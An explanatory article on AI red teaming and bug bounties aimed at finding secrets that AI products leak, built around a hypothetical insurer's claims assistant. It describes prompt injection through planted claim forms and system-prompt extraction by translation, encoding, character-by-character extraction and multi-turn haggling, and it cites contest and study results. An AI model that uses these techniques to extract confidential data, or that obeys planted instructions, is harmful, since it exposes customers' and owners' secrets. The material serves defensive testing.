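# AI red teaming and the use of bug-bounty hackers to find secrets that AI products leak

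## What red teaming is and what changes when the target is an AI product

Red teaming means attacking a plan, a building or a computer system with the owner's permission, to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. The attackers are called the red team, and the defenders are called the blue team. AI red teaming tests AI products, such as chatbots and office assistants, for many kinds of failure, including abusive language, dangerous advice and leaks. A leak occurs when a product gives a user information it should have withheld, such as a trade secret, another customer's records, a password or the maker's own confidential instructions. Some companies rely on their own staff to find leaks. Others also pay ethical hackers, who look for security flaws with permission and report them to the owner.

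### From war games to computer security

The red in "red teaming" goes back to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army took up in the early nineteenth century, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the usage from there to the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red meant the Soviet Union.

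Military red teams did more than simulate battles. In the early 1970s the US Navy set up a programme to work out how the Soviet Union might put American missile submarines at risk. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a review by a Pentagon advisory panel, credits the programme's long life largely to steady funding, access to the details of the target, freedom to criticise, and a senior official outside the submarine programme who could order corrections. The review also broadens the term "red team" to cover devil's advocates and independent advisers, and notes that the term was fairly new.

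*Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) dates concern about computer security to the time-sharing systems of the 1960s, which let several people use one machine at once and held their data side by side in main memory. In 1967 Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA) told a conference that designers must assume users' programs are hostile and prevent them from reading or overwriting each other's data. RAND staff had already tried to break into some early systems on the government's behalf. In 1972 a panel under the consultant James Anderson reported to the Air Force that "tiger teams" had succeeded whenever they attacked the security controls of existing systems.

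Schell (1979), an Air Force officer who took part in those attacks, recalled in *Computer Security* that his team worked as an ordinary user with limited access and found serious weaknesses every time, within hours or days. One IBM computer held closely guarded information about Air Force procurement. The team asked for the password file by name, and the machine printed every user's password and kept no record of the request. On Multics, an operating system with a strong reputation for security, the team planted a hidden bypass of fewer than ten instructions, which the manufacturer could not find even after learning how it worked. The manufacturer later repaired the flaws the team had reported, but the repairs introduced a new one, and the team got in again.

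Schell distinguished computers on which every user may read everything from computers that hold material some users may not see. Guards and fences are enough to protect the first kind, but in the second, the computer's own software has to control who can read what. This distinction applies almost unchanged to AI products. A company faces the second, harder problem when it loads confidential files into an AI assistant and opens the assistant to people who have no right to read them.

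According to Majumdar and colleagues, the NSA formed red teams for classified systems in the 1980s, and "red team" eventually replaced the older name, "tiger team". They date tiger teams to the 1990s, which is about twenty years too late. After the September 2001 attacks, red teaming expanded to include physical entry and deceiving staff.

### Four kinds of security work

An owner who wants outsiders to look for weaknesses can choose among at least four arrangements, any of which can be used to search for leaks.

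| | Aim | Duration | Who takes part | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | Find as many exploitable weaknesses as possible in named systems | Days to weeks | A small professional team | A fee or salary, whatever the result |
| Red team exercise | Reach one set objective and test the defenders | Often months | A specialist team, against defenders who may have no warning | A fee or salary, whatever the result |
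| Vulnerability disclosure programme | Give outsiders a place to report flaws | Open-ended | Anyone | Usually none |
| Bug bounty | Attract many outsiders to look for flaws | Open-ended or a set period | Ethical hackers, by open call or invitation | A reward for each valid report |

In a penetration test, the owner names the systems to test, and the testers find what they can in the time allowed and then write a report. SureCloud, a vendor, says these tests usually last days to weeks.

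A red team has one objective, such as obtaining a copy of the payroll, and the number of flaws it finds hardly matters. It may use a forged email or an unlocked door. Arora, in *Pentesting V. Red Teaming V. Bug Bounty*, a guide for the security firm NCC Group, stresses stealth, because the owner also wants to know whether the defenders notice. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Meet the Hackers* (2022) adds that the defenders do not always know about the exercise beforehand. European financial institutions face particularly demanding tests. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets a standard for testing live systems using intelligence about real attackers. SureCloud estimates that a test under the EU's financial resilience law takes around six months from preparation to completion.

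A vulnerability disclosure programme gives outsiders a channel for reporting flaws under published rules. The organisation does not commission any testing. HackerOne's *CISA Binding Operational Directive 20-01* summarises what the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) required of federal agencies in 2020. Each agency's policy must state its scope (which systems outsiders may test and how), explain how to submit a report, and commit the agency not to pursue legal action.

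CISA (2019) defines a bug bounty as a programme that pays researchers "for valid and impactful findings". The US federal government launched its first, Hack the Pentagon, in 2016 (Bugcrowd, 2025). The Ministry of Defence invites a group of hackers to attack a specific system over a set period, and pays more for flaws that score higher on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard scale of severity.

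How testers are paid affects what they test. A penetration tester is paid even if the system proves sound, but a bounty hunter who finds nothing earns nothing, and so has good reason to prefer targets that look likely to yield a bounty. An owner who receives no reports therefore cannot tell whether the product withstood attack or nobody seriously tested it. This is one reason to use bounties to supplement commissioned testing, as Arora also advises. The Ministry of Defence likewise recommends bounties mainly for mature systems, after simpler tests have caught the flaws that are easy to find.

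These names overlap in practice. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* describes a 2020 White House memorandum that classifies open reporting channels, paid bounties and private penetration tests as forms of vulnerability disclosure programme. Someone who commissions a test should therefore write down its aim, duration, payment and participants rather than rely on the label to convey them.

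HackerOne and Bugcrowd are intermediaries between owners and hackers. An owner registers with a platform and announces a programme there. The platform supplies the infrastructure, policies and process, hackers send in reports, and the owner pays for the ones it accepts. Platforms also recruit hackers, and Bugcrowd's sales page *Bug Bounty Program (BBP)* advertises teams that the company picks for each customer by skill, interest and past performance. Some of the platforms' work involves no bounties. ITPro's *CISA launches security bug reporting program* reports that CISA chose Bugcrowd to help launch an unpaid reporting site for federal agencies, with a guaranteed response to every report. Arora warns that an owner still needs trained people for triage, the work of checking incoming reports, discarding invalid ones and ranking the rest.

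### The parts of an AI product

Customers rarely deal with a model alone, though people often speak of testing "the model". For example, an insurance company might put an assistant on its website to answer questions about claims.

The central component is the trained model, a very large collection of numbers adjusted during training until the model can continue almost any text plausibly. Those numbers may preserve some passages from the training text closely enough for the model to reproduce them. The insurer adds a system prompt, which gives the model instructions before the customer's first message, such as which topics to avoid and when to offer a settlement. The conversation is everything the customer and the assistant have written so far. A retrieval store holds documents, here policy handbooks and claim files, and software fetches the relevant ones for the model to use in its answers.

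Tools let the model act, for instance by looking up an account or sending an email. A model that can act through tools is an agent. CDAO, the US defence department's AI office, uses the word for any program that relies on a language model for complex tasks requiring planning and external tools. Output filters are separate checks on a reply before the customer sees it, and might block anything that looks like a card number.

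Suppose a customer asks why the company turned down her claim. Software searches the store and pulls out her file and a page of the handbook. It joins the system prompt, those documents, the earlier conversation and the new question into one long text and feeds it to the model, which produces a reply piece by piece. If the model's output includes a request for a tool, software runs the tool, adds the result to the text and feeds it all back to the model. The filter then checks the reply.

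The joining step matters most for secrets because anything in the joined text can turn up in the reply. Makers mark off the system prompt from the customer's words and train models to give it priority, but that priority is a learned tendency and can fail. An operating system can prevent one program from reading another's memory, which is the protection Peters wanted in 1967, but a model has no comparable barrier between the parts of its input. If the search software fetches another customer's file by mistake, instructing the model not to reveal it is a weak safeguard. A permission check before the file enters the text is the reliable control.

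### What differs from ordinary software

A conventional program will normally do the same thing each time it receives the same input under the same conditions. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and most products then choose among the likely ones partly at random, so the same attack can fail nine times and work on the tenth. *AVISE* (2026), a framework for testing the security of AI systems, cites a finding that most testing tools for language models nonetheless treat each run as an isolated event. If an attack works in 2 per cent of independent attempts, a tester has about an 82 per cent chance of seeing only failures in ten attempts, and about a 13 per cent chance in a hundred. Testers therefore repeat an attack and report its attack success rate, the share of attempts in which it achieved its stated goal.

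The product also changes between tests, so earlier results may not hold for the current version. TechTarget's *What is AI red teaming?* attributes this to models that learn and adapt over time, but often the maker has switched to a new version of the model or someone has edited the system prompt.

Attacks on conventional software usually require some technical skill, whereas an attack on a chatbot can be a politely worded request. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out in 2023 that people write jailbreaks (inputs that make a model give what its maker trained or told it to refuse) in ordinary language and need no access to the model's inner workings. This allows many more people to take part in tests, but it also increases the number of potential attackers. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) lists past exercises by crowdworkers, subject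 experts and specialist red teamers, with fewer than a hundred participants in some and more than a thousand in others. Filters are also less reliable than in conventional software, because one that catches a particular wording may miss a paraphrase or a translation.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker doesn't have to be in the conversation, because the text can be in a web page, file or email that the model reads during a task.

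Flaws in AI products are also harder to repair. When a tester reports that a web form accepts input it should reject, a programmer can often fix it by changing a few lines of code. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) observe in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that many of the best-known weaknesses in AI systems have no known fix. They point to slightly altered images that a classifier mislabels, a problem researchers have studied for over a decade with little progress. Nobody can pick out a faulty number to correct among the billions that make up a language model. The maker can train the model further on the attacks that worked or add a filter, but close variants of those attacks may still work.

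Conventional computing has a few such cases. Sinha and colleagues mention Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, and the insecure protocol that routes traffic across the internet. Engineers manage both by blocking known attacks and adding other layers of defence. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI, with designs that do not depend on a perfectly secure model. Some flaws in AI products can still be repaired in ordinary code, though. If the insurer's assistant shows one customer another's file because the search software never checked permissions, engineers can fix the search software.

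What counts as a failure is also less clear for an AI product than in a conventional test, where the attackers either read the file or did not. CSET (2025) lists as open questions what it means to "break" a model and what counts as a vulnerability in one. The answers depend on who is asking; *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) concludes that social values and the priorities of particular disciplines shape red teaming. Secrets are easier to define than offensiveness, but each test still needs to define them. One company may treat its system prompt as confidential while another publishes the whole text, so the same disclosure would be a serious finding only for the first. Majumdar and colleagues advise owners to state at the outset what they cannot allow a system to do. Testers can also plant a secret, as the organisers of a 2023 contest at the hacker conference DEF CON did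 with a fake credit card number.

### Testing for security and testing for safety

CSET uses "AI security" for defending systems against malicious actors and "AI safety" for reducing harm from misuse or malfunction. A safety tester might try to get a chatbot to give instructions for making a poison. If it does, members of the public could be harmed, but nobody has broken into anything or read anyone's files. A security tester checks whether an attacker can read, alter or disable something that belongs to someone else. Security specialists call protection against these three things confidentiality, integrity and availability. A leak is a failure of confidentiality, so searching for leaks is mainly security work.

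Testing for harmful output and testing for leaks use many of the same techniques. A trick of wording that produces a poison recipe may also produce the system prompt. The rest of the work differs. A company may need a chemist or a psychologist to judge a safety finding, and Sinha and colleagues also recommend steps to protect testers from disturbing content. To judge a leak, the company has to check its records to see, for example, whether an address belongs to a real customer or the model made it up.

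An AI product can leak secrets without an attacker. An employee may ask an innocent question about pay scales and receive a colleague's salary in the answer. TechTarget's guide includes incidental failures in AI red teaming, whereas traditional red teams concentrate on deliberate attacks. Testers who try only clever attacks will miss leaks like the salary, so some of them should behave like ordinary users.

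### The argument over the name

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *red team* as people "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack". Its entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* instead describes a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", often in collaboration with the developers, and does not require emulating an adversary. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, used much the same wording and counted harmful or discriminatory outputs among the flaws. The term's definition was already in question in 2017, when an NDU Press review of Micah Zenko's book *Red Team* complained of "a small problem of definitions".

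In 2023, CSET complained that people had come to use "red teaming" for little more than typing prompts into a chatbot, which is closer to stress testing than to what security professionals mean by the term. This narrow usage leaves out AI systems that are not language models, as well as attacks such as stealing the model itself or extracting data through a connected plugin. Two years later, CSET still found the definition "fuzzier" than in cybersecurity and most exercises limited to a model in isolation. Testing the model alone will not reveal some of the ways an app can fail when it exchanges data with a search engine.

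Newer work uses the term in other ways. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) criticizes automated methods for blurring the line between red teaming and benchmarking, the scoring of models on a standard set of tests. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) uses the term for simulated attacks on AI companies, meant to prevent the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A company that says it red-teamed its product may mean that testers spent an afternoon writing prompts or that they spent months trying to break in.

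Majumdar and colleagues consider even the security meaning of red teaming too narrow. They regard red teaming as a critical-thinking exercise that the cybersecurity field "coopted" and turned into a hunt for clever exploits. They would begin by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, and continue through design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and the product's retirement. Lawyers and managers would take part as well as engineers, and they would examine the organisation as well as the software.

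Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teaming includes too little cybersecurity. They draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on conventional red teaming. All of the AI papers reported an attack on an AI component, but none reported planning before the engagement, scanning the system or attacking its ordinary software. None of the conventional papers reported an attack on an AI component. Commercial teams may work differently from what researchers publish, but *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) also describes the field as fragmented and short on standard methods. Sinha and colleagues propose treating AI red teaming as a branch of conventional red teaming, which has written rules of engagement, explicit assumptions about who the attacker is, and established ways of reporting flaws.

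Sinha and colleagues acknowledge an opposing camp, which holds that AI differs in kind from other software, that it needs its own reporting centres and bounty programmes, and that the habits of cybersecurity could stifle a young field. That camp is right that a report form for conventional bugs has no obvious place for an attack that works one time in fifty. But Sinha and colleagues have the better case on leaks, because someone who wants the insurer's claim files does not care whether they come out through a jailbreak or an unprotected database, and a test that covers only one of those routes will miss leaks through the other. The contribution of Majumdar and colleagues applies earlier, at the design stage, when a red team could ask why the assistant needs the insurer's settlement limits in its system prompt. If the insurer leaves them out, no customer can talk the assistant into revealing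 them.

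## Planning the test: what must stay secret and who will look for it

Microsoft's AI red team dates from 2018 and had tested more than a hundred generative AI products by October 2024. Its paper *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) advises testers to start with the harm that could follow from the product in the setting where people use it, and then work backwards to the ways someone might cause that harm, rather than start with attacks that worked on other chatbots. The setting matters because a leak is far more serious when a model summarises patient records than when the same model helps a novelist.

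A test for leaks should start with a list of what the product must not reveal, where each item is stored and who may see it. The team needs to record who may see each item because most secrets can be shared with some people. For example, a claim file is confidential, but the customer who made the claim has a right to read it.

### Listing the secrets

Staff can draw up the list by tracing everything that reaches the model. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a training company's guide to a widely used list of AI risks, names the system prompt, the user's messages, retrieved documents, replies from tools, stored memory and the conversation so far. For each of these, staff note what confidential material it contains and whether an outsider can write to it, because an attacker could plant instructions there. They then list the tools and the account each one uses. A tool that only needs to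 read claims may use an account that can also change them.

Business rules are usually in the system prompt, because the maker wants the model to follow them. Company files are in the retrieval store, and customer records are in a database that the assistant can query. Access keys are long passwords that one program uses to identify itself to another. They belong in the software that runs the tools, but developers sometimes paste them into a prompt or tool description. The owner can move or delete all of these once someone notices them.

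Private training data is harder to withdraw. If a company trained its model on old customer letters, the model may have memorized some passages, and no permission check can separate one customer's details from another's within its weights. The company may not know what the training text contained. SC Media reports that an audit by the security firm Truffle Security found more than 12,000 live keys and other credentials in open datasets used to train language models.

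The model's design, including its source code and training methods, can also be a secret. A company that rents a model from a developer does not own this secret, so it should agree with the developer before the test on whether testers may try to uncover it.

Dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a nerve agent, needs separate treatment because the model should withhold it from practically every user. Checking who is asking therefore does little good. The team will also need a specialist to judge whether an answer is accurate enough to be dangerous. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that small models often contain too little information about such subjects for the test to be worth running.

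### The insurer's claims assistant

Suppose claims staff also use the insurer's claims assistant to summarise new claims. Its system prompt states the largest settlement the assistant may offer without asking a member of staff. Its file store contains the prices that repair firms charge the insurer, its database holds every customer's claims, and its payment tool uses a key to send money.

| Secret | Attacker | Route | Damage | Evidence of a leak |
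|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement limit | A claimant who wants a larger payout | Talking the assistant into repeating its instructions, or haggling | Claimants hold out for the maximum | The exact limit in force during the test |
| Supplier price list | A repair firm posing as a customer | A question about repairs that leads the search software to fetch the list | Suppliers see each other's prices and raise their own | A price that appears only in the list |
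| Other customers' claims | A fraudster with an ordinary account | Asking about another person's claim, or hiding instructions in a claim form that staff will open | Exposed medical and bank details, and fraud against the people concerned | Details of a claim that belongs to a different account |
| Payment key | A criminal who wants to send money directly | An error message or tool description that includes the key | Payments that bypass the assistant and its checks | The key itself, confirmed against the insurer's records |

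The claim form is easy to overlook because the attacker never sees the leak happen in a conversation. The fraudster submits a claim containing hidden instructions. When a staff member asks the assistant for a summary, it reads the form while using that person's database access, which is much wider than the fraudster's. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column by a Japanese IT company, quotes a similar warning about text planted in support tickets and feedback forms.

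An honest customer who asks why the insurer paid only £600 for a new bumper may also learn the supplier's price. Bullwinkel and colleagues allow for this by recording an "actor" for each finding, who may be a criminal or an ordinary user. They also record the weakness that made the failure possible and the steps to reproduce it. The insurer should add who can repair each weakness, since Microsoft's red team finds problems but leaves repairs to the product teams.

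The insurer will not have time to test every route equally. Bullwinkel and colleagues say the practical aim of security is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it. By that measure, the payment key and the claims database deserve the most effort. The settlement limit might be worth a few hundred pounds to any one claimant. Few people would spend weeks trying to extract it, but thousands of claimants might try for ten minutes.

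### OWASP's advice on sensitive information and system prompts

The widely used list is the *Top 10 for LLM Applications* (LLM stands for large language model). The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, published the current edition in early August 2026 and credits hundreds of AI security experts with developing it (OWASP, 2026). According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security vendor Invicti, a vote of practitioners determined three-quarters of the ranking, and incidents from public vulnerability databases determined the rest. Invicti reports that 6,639 of those incidents were detailed enough to classify.

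Prompt injection ranks first in OWASP's top ten and sensitive information disclosure second. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP now defines the second entry as a system built on a language model exposing confidential, regulated, privileged or proprietary data through an unauthorised channel. That entry ranked about the same in the vote as in the incident data, but prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP attributes the gap to companies' efforts to block such attacks. That may be right, but a company whose assistant leaks a customer's claim also has little reason to report it to a public database. A low incident count is therefore a poor reason to leave prompt injection out of a test.

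OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure* covers personal details, health and financial records, business data, credentials and legal documents. It recommends giving each user and process access only to the data it needs. A product's owner may also write restrictions into the system prompt, but OWASP warns that the model may not follow them.

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises owners not to treat the system prompt as a secret or rely on it for security. Passwords, keys and descriptions of who may do what should stay out of it. Software outside the model should decide what each user can see, and a separate check should inspect the model's output. If an assistant's tasks need different levels of access, the owner should split the tasks among several agents and give each only the access it needs. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly conclude from their own tests that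 anyone who puts private information into a model's input must assume the model will output it.

The 2026 edition renames this entry "hidden context exposure" and ranks it eighth. It now covers everything the model receives that users are not meant to see, including tool descriptions and retrieved policy documents. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* explains that the severity depends on the contents. Extracting a prompt that only sets a polite tone is an informational finding, while extracting one that contains a working key can be critical. In *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release*, rharang tells companies to publish their system prompts. An insurer that decides against this can still ask which lines it would have to delete before publishing. Those lines belong outside the prompt, and finding them takes an hour of reading and no attack.

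The 2025 entry on system prompts gives the example of a bank chatbot whose prompt states a transaction limit of $5,000 a day, which attackers who read the prompt could get around. Knowing the limit would help them only if the bank relied on the chatbot, rather than its payment software, to enforce it. The insurer's settlement limit is different. Enforcing it in the payment software would prevent overpayments, but a claimant who knew the limit could still hold out for the full amount. To keep the number out of the prompt, the insurer can have ordinary software calculate an offer for each claim and pass only that offer to the model.

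A determined claimant might still find the limit by haggling. Suppose the limit is a multiple of £100, up to £10,000, and the assistant will say whether it could pay any sum the claimant names. A claimant who halves the 100 possible limits with each question needs at most seven questions. OWASP notes more generally that attackers can work out many of a prompt's rules from the application's behaviour without seeing the wording. The test plan should therefore include someone who haggles. The insurer could guard against haggling by passing the claim to a member of staff after the second rejected demand.

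### Canaries, test accounts and a separate copy

Trying to extract real secrets creates two problems. If the attack succeeds, the tester sees private data, such as a customer's medical history. The tester may also be unable to tell whether the data is real, because models generate convincing but false names and figures. Planting fake secrets in advance and trying to extract those instead solves both problems.

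A canary is a unique made-up string that proves a leak if it turns up where it should not. It could be 16 random characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. There are about 18 quintillion such strings, so a model that produces the right one has not guessed it. If the team plants a different canary in the prompt, in each sensitive file and in each test customer's record, the string also shows where the leak came from. (Researchers plant canaries in training data too, to measure memorisation.)

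An output filter that looks for bank details will let through a random code that stands in for them, so the test would report a leak that the filter would have stopped. The insurer should therefore also plant realistic fakes. It can set the limit in the test version to £4,137, because a model that was guessing would more likely give £4,000 or £5,000. It can add an invented repair firm with odd prices to the supplier list. It can also give the payment tool a key in the correct format that moves no money and alerts the security staff if anyone tries it.

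If a tester types a canary into the conversation, the model may repeat it without having leaked anything. Scoring software should ignore the canary if it appears after that point. It is better still if the people attacking the product don't know the canaries.

Testers use test accounts to check for cross-tenant leaks, in which one customer's data reaches another customer of the same service. The insurer creates two fictional customers, each with one claim and a canary in the file. A tester logs in as the first customer and tries to obtain the second's claim. If the second customer's canary appears, the tester has proved a leak without seeing any real person's data.

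A separate test environment is a working copy of the product with fictional data. It should have the same model version, system prompt, search software, permissions and filters as the live product, but its payment tool should connect to a dummy bank. Testers can then submit hostile claim forms without the risk that a real claims handler will open one. HackerDNA points out that secrets can escape through the requests a model sends to its tools, its written reasoning and logs, so the team should keep all of these as well as the replies and search them for canaries.

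HackerDNA observes that most real leaks are more mundane than a clever attack. The search software has access to a carelessly shared drive and returns a document that nobody meant to include. Testing the copy will never find such a document, because the copy contains only the clean, fictional files the team put there. Staff who are entitled to see the live files should therefore search them for salaries, contracts and keys, and testers should repeat some of their attacks on the live product from test accounts. If real personal data appears, HackerDNA advises stopping once the leak is proven and neither keeping nor sharing the data.

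### What Microsoft's testers found

Academic attacks on AI often require full access to the model's weights, to calculate which small changes to an input will produce a chosen output. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple methods, such as handwritten prompts and conversations that approach a forbidden subject gradually, often work just as well and sometimes better. Real attackers also mostly use simple methods, since few companies give outsiders full access to their models. The insurer can therefore learn a good deal from testers who have only a customer account.

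The most effective attacks usually combined several weaknesses across a product. In one operation, Microsoft's testers used prompts in languages rare in training data to learn the names of the product's internal functions. They then planted instructions in content the model would read, which led it to write a script calling those functions. Running the script sent private user data out of the system.

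Some weaknesses had nothing to do with the model. Microsoft's testers found that an AI video-processing service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-handling component. An attacker could upload a specially made file to make the service send requests to internal systems that outsiders cannot normally reach. The insurer would face the same risk if customers could upload videos of damaged cars. Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite a leak that questioning the assistant would not have exposed. Weiss and colleagues reconstructed encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot by observing the lengths of the small pieces in which the replies were sent.

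A model's abilities affect which attacks are worth trying. A large model can often process instructions written in base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, that a small model may not be able to interpret. In tests, Microsoft's larger Phi-3 models generally followed users' instructions better than the smaller ones, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that this may also make a model easier to jailbreak. If the insurer switches to a more capable model, it should therefore review its list of attacks as well as repeat the old ones.

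### Using one model to attack another

An automated test typically uses a target, an attacking model and a scorer. The target here is the test copy of the claims assistant. The testers give the attacking model a goal, such as obtaining the invented repair firm's prices, and the scorer checks whether each of the target's replies meets it. After each failed attempt, the attacking model receives the reply and the scorer's verdict and writes a new message. This continues until an attempt succeeds or the budget runs out.

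PyRIT is Microsoft's free tool for this work. Bullwinkel and colleagues say it enabled their team to move from fully manual testing to testing with automated support. It includes collections of prompts, converters that rewrite a prompt in another form such as base64, and several published attack strategies. One of them, PAIR, repeatedly revises a single prompt based on the target's replies. TAP tries several revisions at once and drops the unpromising ones, and Crescendo starts with harmless questions and moves towards the goal over several turns. PyRIT can also use models without the usual safety training as attackers, which helps because ordinary models may refuse to write attacks.

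Automation makes it practical to repeat an attack hundreds of times and estimate how often it works. The insurer can also rerun the attacks whenever someone edits the system prompt or changes the model.

The scorer can be simple if the team has planted canaries. A program searches the replies and logs for the exact strings, but it should decode common encodings first, because an attacker can ask for the answer in encoded form. Paraphrases are harder to detect. If the assistant says that its limit is "a little over four thousand pounds", a search for 4,137 will miss it, so a person or a model must compare the reply with the secret.

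Bullwinkel and colleagues found that models judged simple matters well, such as whether a reply contained hate speech, but were less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity. Newer models may do better than those of early 2025, but even a small error rate can produce many false alarms in a large test. If 10 of 10,000 conversations contain a leak, and the scorer catches all ten but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, about 100 of its 110 alarms will be false. A person should therefore check the flagged conversations, along with a sample of the others to find leaks the scorer missed.

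Software can now run much of an attack by itself. OWASP's *LLM Exploit Generation Guide 2.0* (2026) compares attacks by autonomous AI agents with attacks in which a person guided the AI, both against live cybersecurity targets. Both reduced the expertise an attacker needed but did not eliminate it. The autonomous agents often produced noisy, repetitive activity, while the guided attacks could be quieter. The comparison covered computer attacks in general, but it suggests that an insurer should have a person direct at least some of the testing if it wants to know whether its staff would notice a careful intruder.

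### Choosing between staff, automation and outsiders

The insurer's own staff should search for secrets before outsiders do. They can read the system prompt, look through the live file store and check the permissions behind each tool, and they can fix much of what they find the same day. The insurer should not have to pay an outsider for finding a key that an employee could have found by opening a file.

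The team next runs automated attacks on the test copy, for goals it can state precisely and score easily. Most of the insurer's secrets meet both conditions because of the canaries. Automation is less useful for deciding which secrets belong on the list, and Bullwinkel and colleagues keep people in charge of setting priorities and designing attacks on whole systems.

Outsiders test last, in keeping with the Ministry of Defence's advice on bounties. They are useful because they do not share the staff's assumptions about how customers behave. A claimant short of money might haggle over a claim seven times, for example, which an insurer's staff might never think to try. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) collects several criticisms of in-house red teams: they may know too much about the product to test it blind, they tend to look for kinds of harm the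 developers have already named, and their members may be too much alike.

Kennedy and colleagues describe three large public exercises that recruited outsiders. One, part of a NIST pilot in autumn 2024, was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. One task was to make a film and television guide reveal spoilers, a harmless stand-in for information that a product should withhold. The organisers then picked testers from the 30 highest scorers for a second, in-person exercise on office software that four owners had submitted. The exercises show that recruiting many outsiders is practical, but Kennedy and colleagues do not report how many of the failures an in-house team would have missed.

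The insurer could copy this two-stage approach on a smaller scale by opening the test copy to a large group, then inviting the best testers to work on the live product from test accounts. However it recruits and pays them, the insurer should tell them which secrets count and what evidence it will accept. To avoid revealing the canaries, it can ask for the invented repair firm's price for a bumper and check each answer against the figure it planted.

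## Testing whether a model reveals its instructions, its hidden reasoning or its design

A claimant who wants to know the insurer's settlement limit can start by asking the assistant for its instructions. This doesn't require breaking into the insurer's systems, because the model processes the system prompt before every reply. The model's hidden reasoning and design are harder to extract, and they matter more to the developer than to an insurer that rents the model. But outsiders have recovered parts of both through normal use of a service.

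### Why a model can repeat its instructions

Language models are good at copying from their input. The claims assistant needs this ability to quote the right clause of a policy, and it can quote its system prompt the same way. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) attributes such leaks to the lack of strict separation between a developer's instructions and outside text.

A line telling the model to keep the limit secret is therefore one more instruction, which competes with whatever the customer asks for. Training can make the model more likely to follow the system prompt. OpenAI reports that extra training raised GPT-5 Mini's score from 0.84 to 0.95 on tests in which the user's instructions conflicted with the system prompt. The model still fails sometimes, and an attacker can keep trying.

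The simplest attack is to ask the model to repeat or summarise the text it was given. An attacker can also ask for a translation or an encoded version, which may get past a filter that looks for the original wording. Other options are to extract a secret one character or one property at a time, or to set a task, such as repairing code, whose answer would naturally include it.

### Telling a true prompt from an invented one

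Some companies regard their prompts as valuable property and have sued over extracted ones. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) measured how easily an outsider could obtain prompts. They gave 11 models prompts from three collections, without any instruction to keep them secret, and tried to extract each one with up to 105 requests. They wrote five of the requests themselves and used GPT-4 to paraphrase those into another hundred. An attack succeeded if the best guess contained at least 90 per cent of the prompt's tokens (words and word fragments) in the right order. The success rate ranged from 68 to 95 per cent depending on the model, and was 86 per cent for GPT-4, at a cost of less than a dollar per prompt.

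A real attacker can't check an extracted prompt against the original, and models readily make up plausible prompts. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for agreement between the answers to separate requests, because invented prompts should vary. They trained a small model on 16,000 extractions to estimate how much of the true prompt an answer contained, given the answers to the other requests. For most of the models they attacked, more than 90% of the answers it rated as reliable were correct.

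The researchers applied the same idea to commercial chatbots by asking for translations of their prompts. Bing Chat had instructions not to discuss its prompt. A request in English failed, but the same request in Japanese worked. Claude 3 Sonnet gave answers in several languages that matched each other. They also matched a published version of its prompt, except for three missing sentences and one extra, which may be because Anthropic edited the prompt in the meantime.

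Zhang and colleagues also tested a filter that blocked any reply sharing five consecutive tokens with the prompt. It completely stopped their original attack on the three models they tried, including GPT-4. But when they asked for the prompt in disguised form, they recovered 68 to 80 per cent of prompts from Llama-2-chat-70B, the largest of the three models in this second test. They recovered almost nothing from the smallest, which could not follow the instructions for disguising the prompt. This kind of filter therefore becomes less useful as models become more capable.

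### Two contests in keeping a secret

Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*, describe a contest at an academic conference in which teams built defences and then attacked one another's. Each defence had to protect a six-character string in the system prompt of GPT-3.5 or Llama-2-70B. Teams could write extra instructions, add a filter in ordinary code and have a model check the replies. The organisers rejected defences that spoiled the chatbot's answers to unrelated questions, which left 44 of the 72 submitted. Attackers could practise on copies with random secrets before making a limited number of scored attempts.

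Attackers broke every defence at least once. Only 4 per cent of the 137,063 conversations produced a secret, but in just over half of the pairings of an attacking team with a defence (610 of 1,186), the team extracted the secret at least once. A test report that gives only the success rate per attempt can therefore make a product look much safer than it is against a persistent attacker.

The three winning defences all included decoy secrets. Attackers noticed that some strings stayed the same from one conversation to the next, concluded they were fake, and told the model to ignore them. Longer conversations also helped attackers. They sent more than one message in 32 per cent of successful conversations but only 18 per cent of unsuccessful ones, so a test that uses only single messages will miss some leaks.

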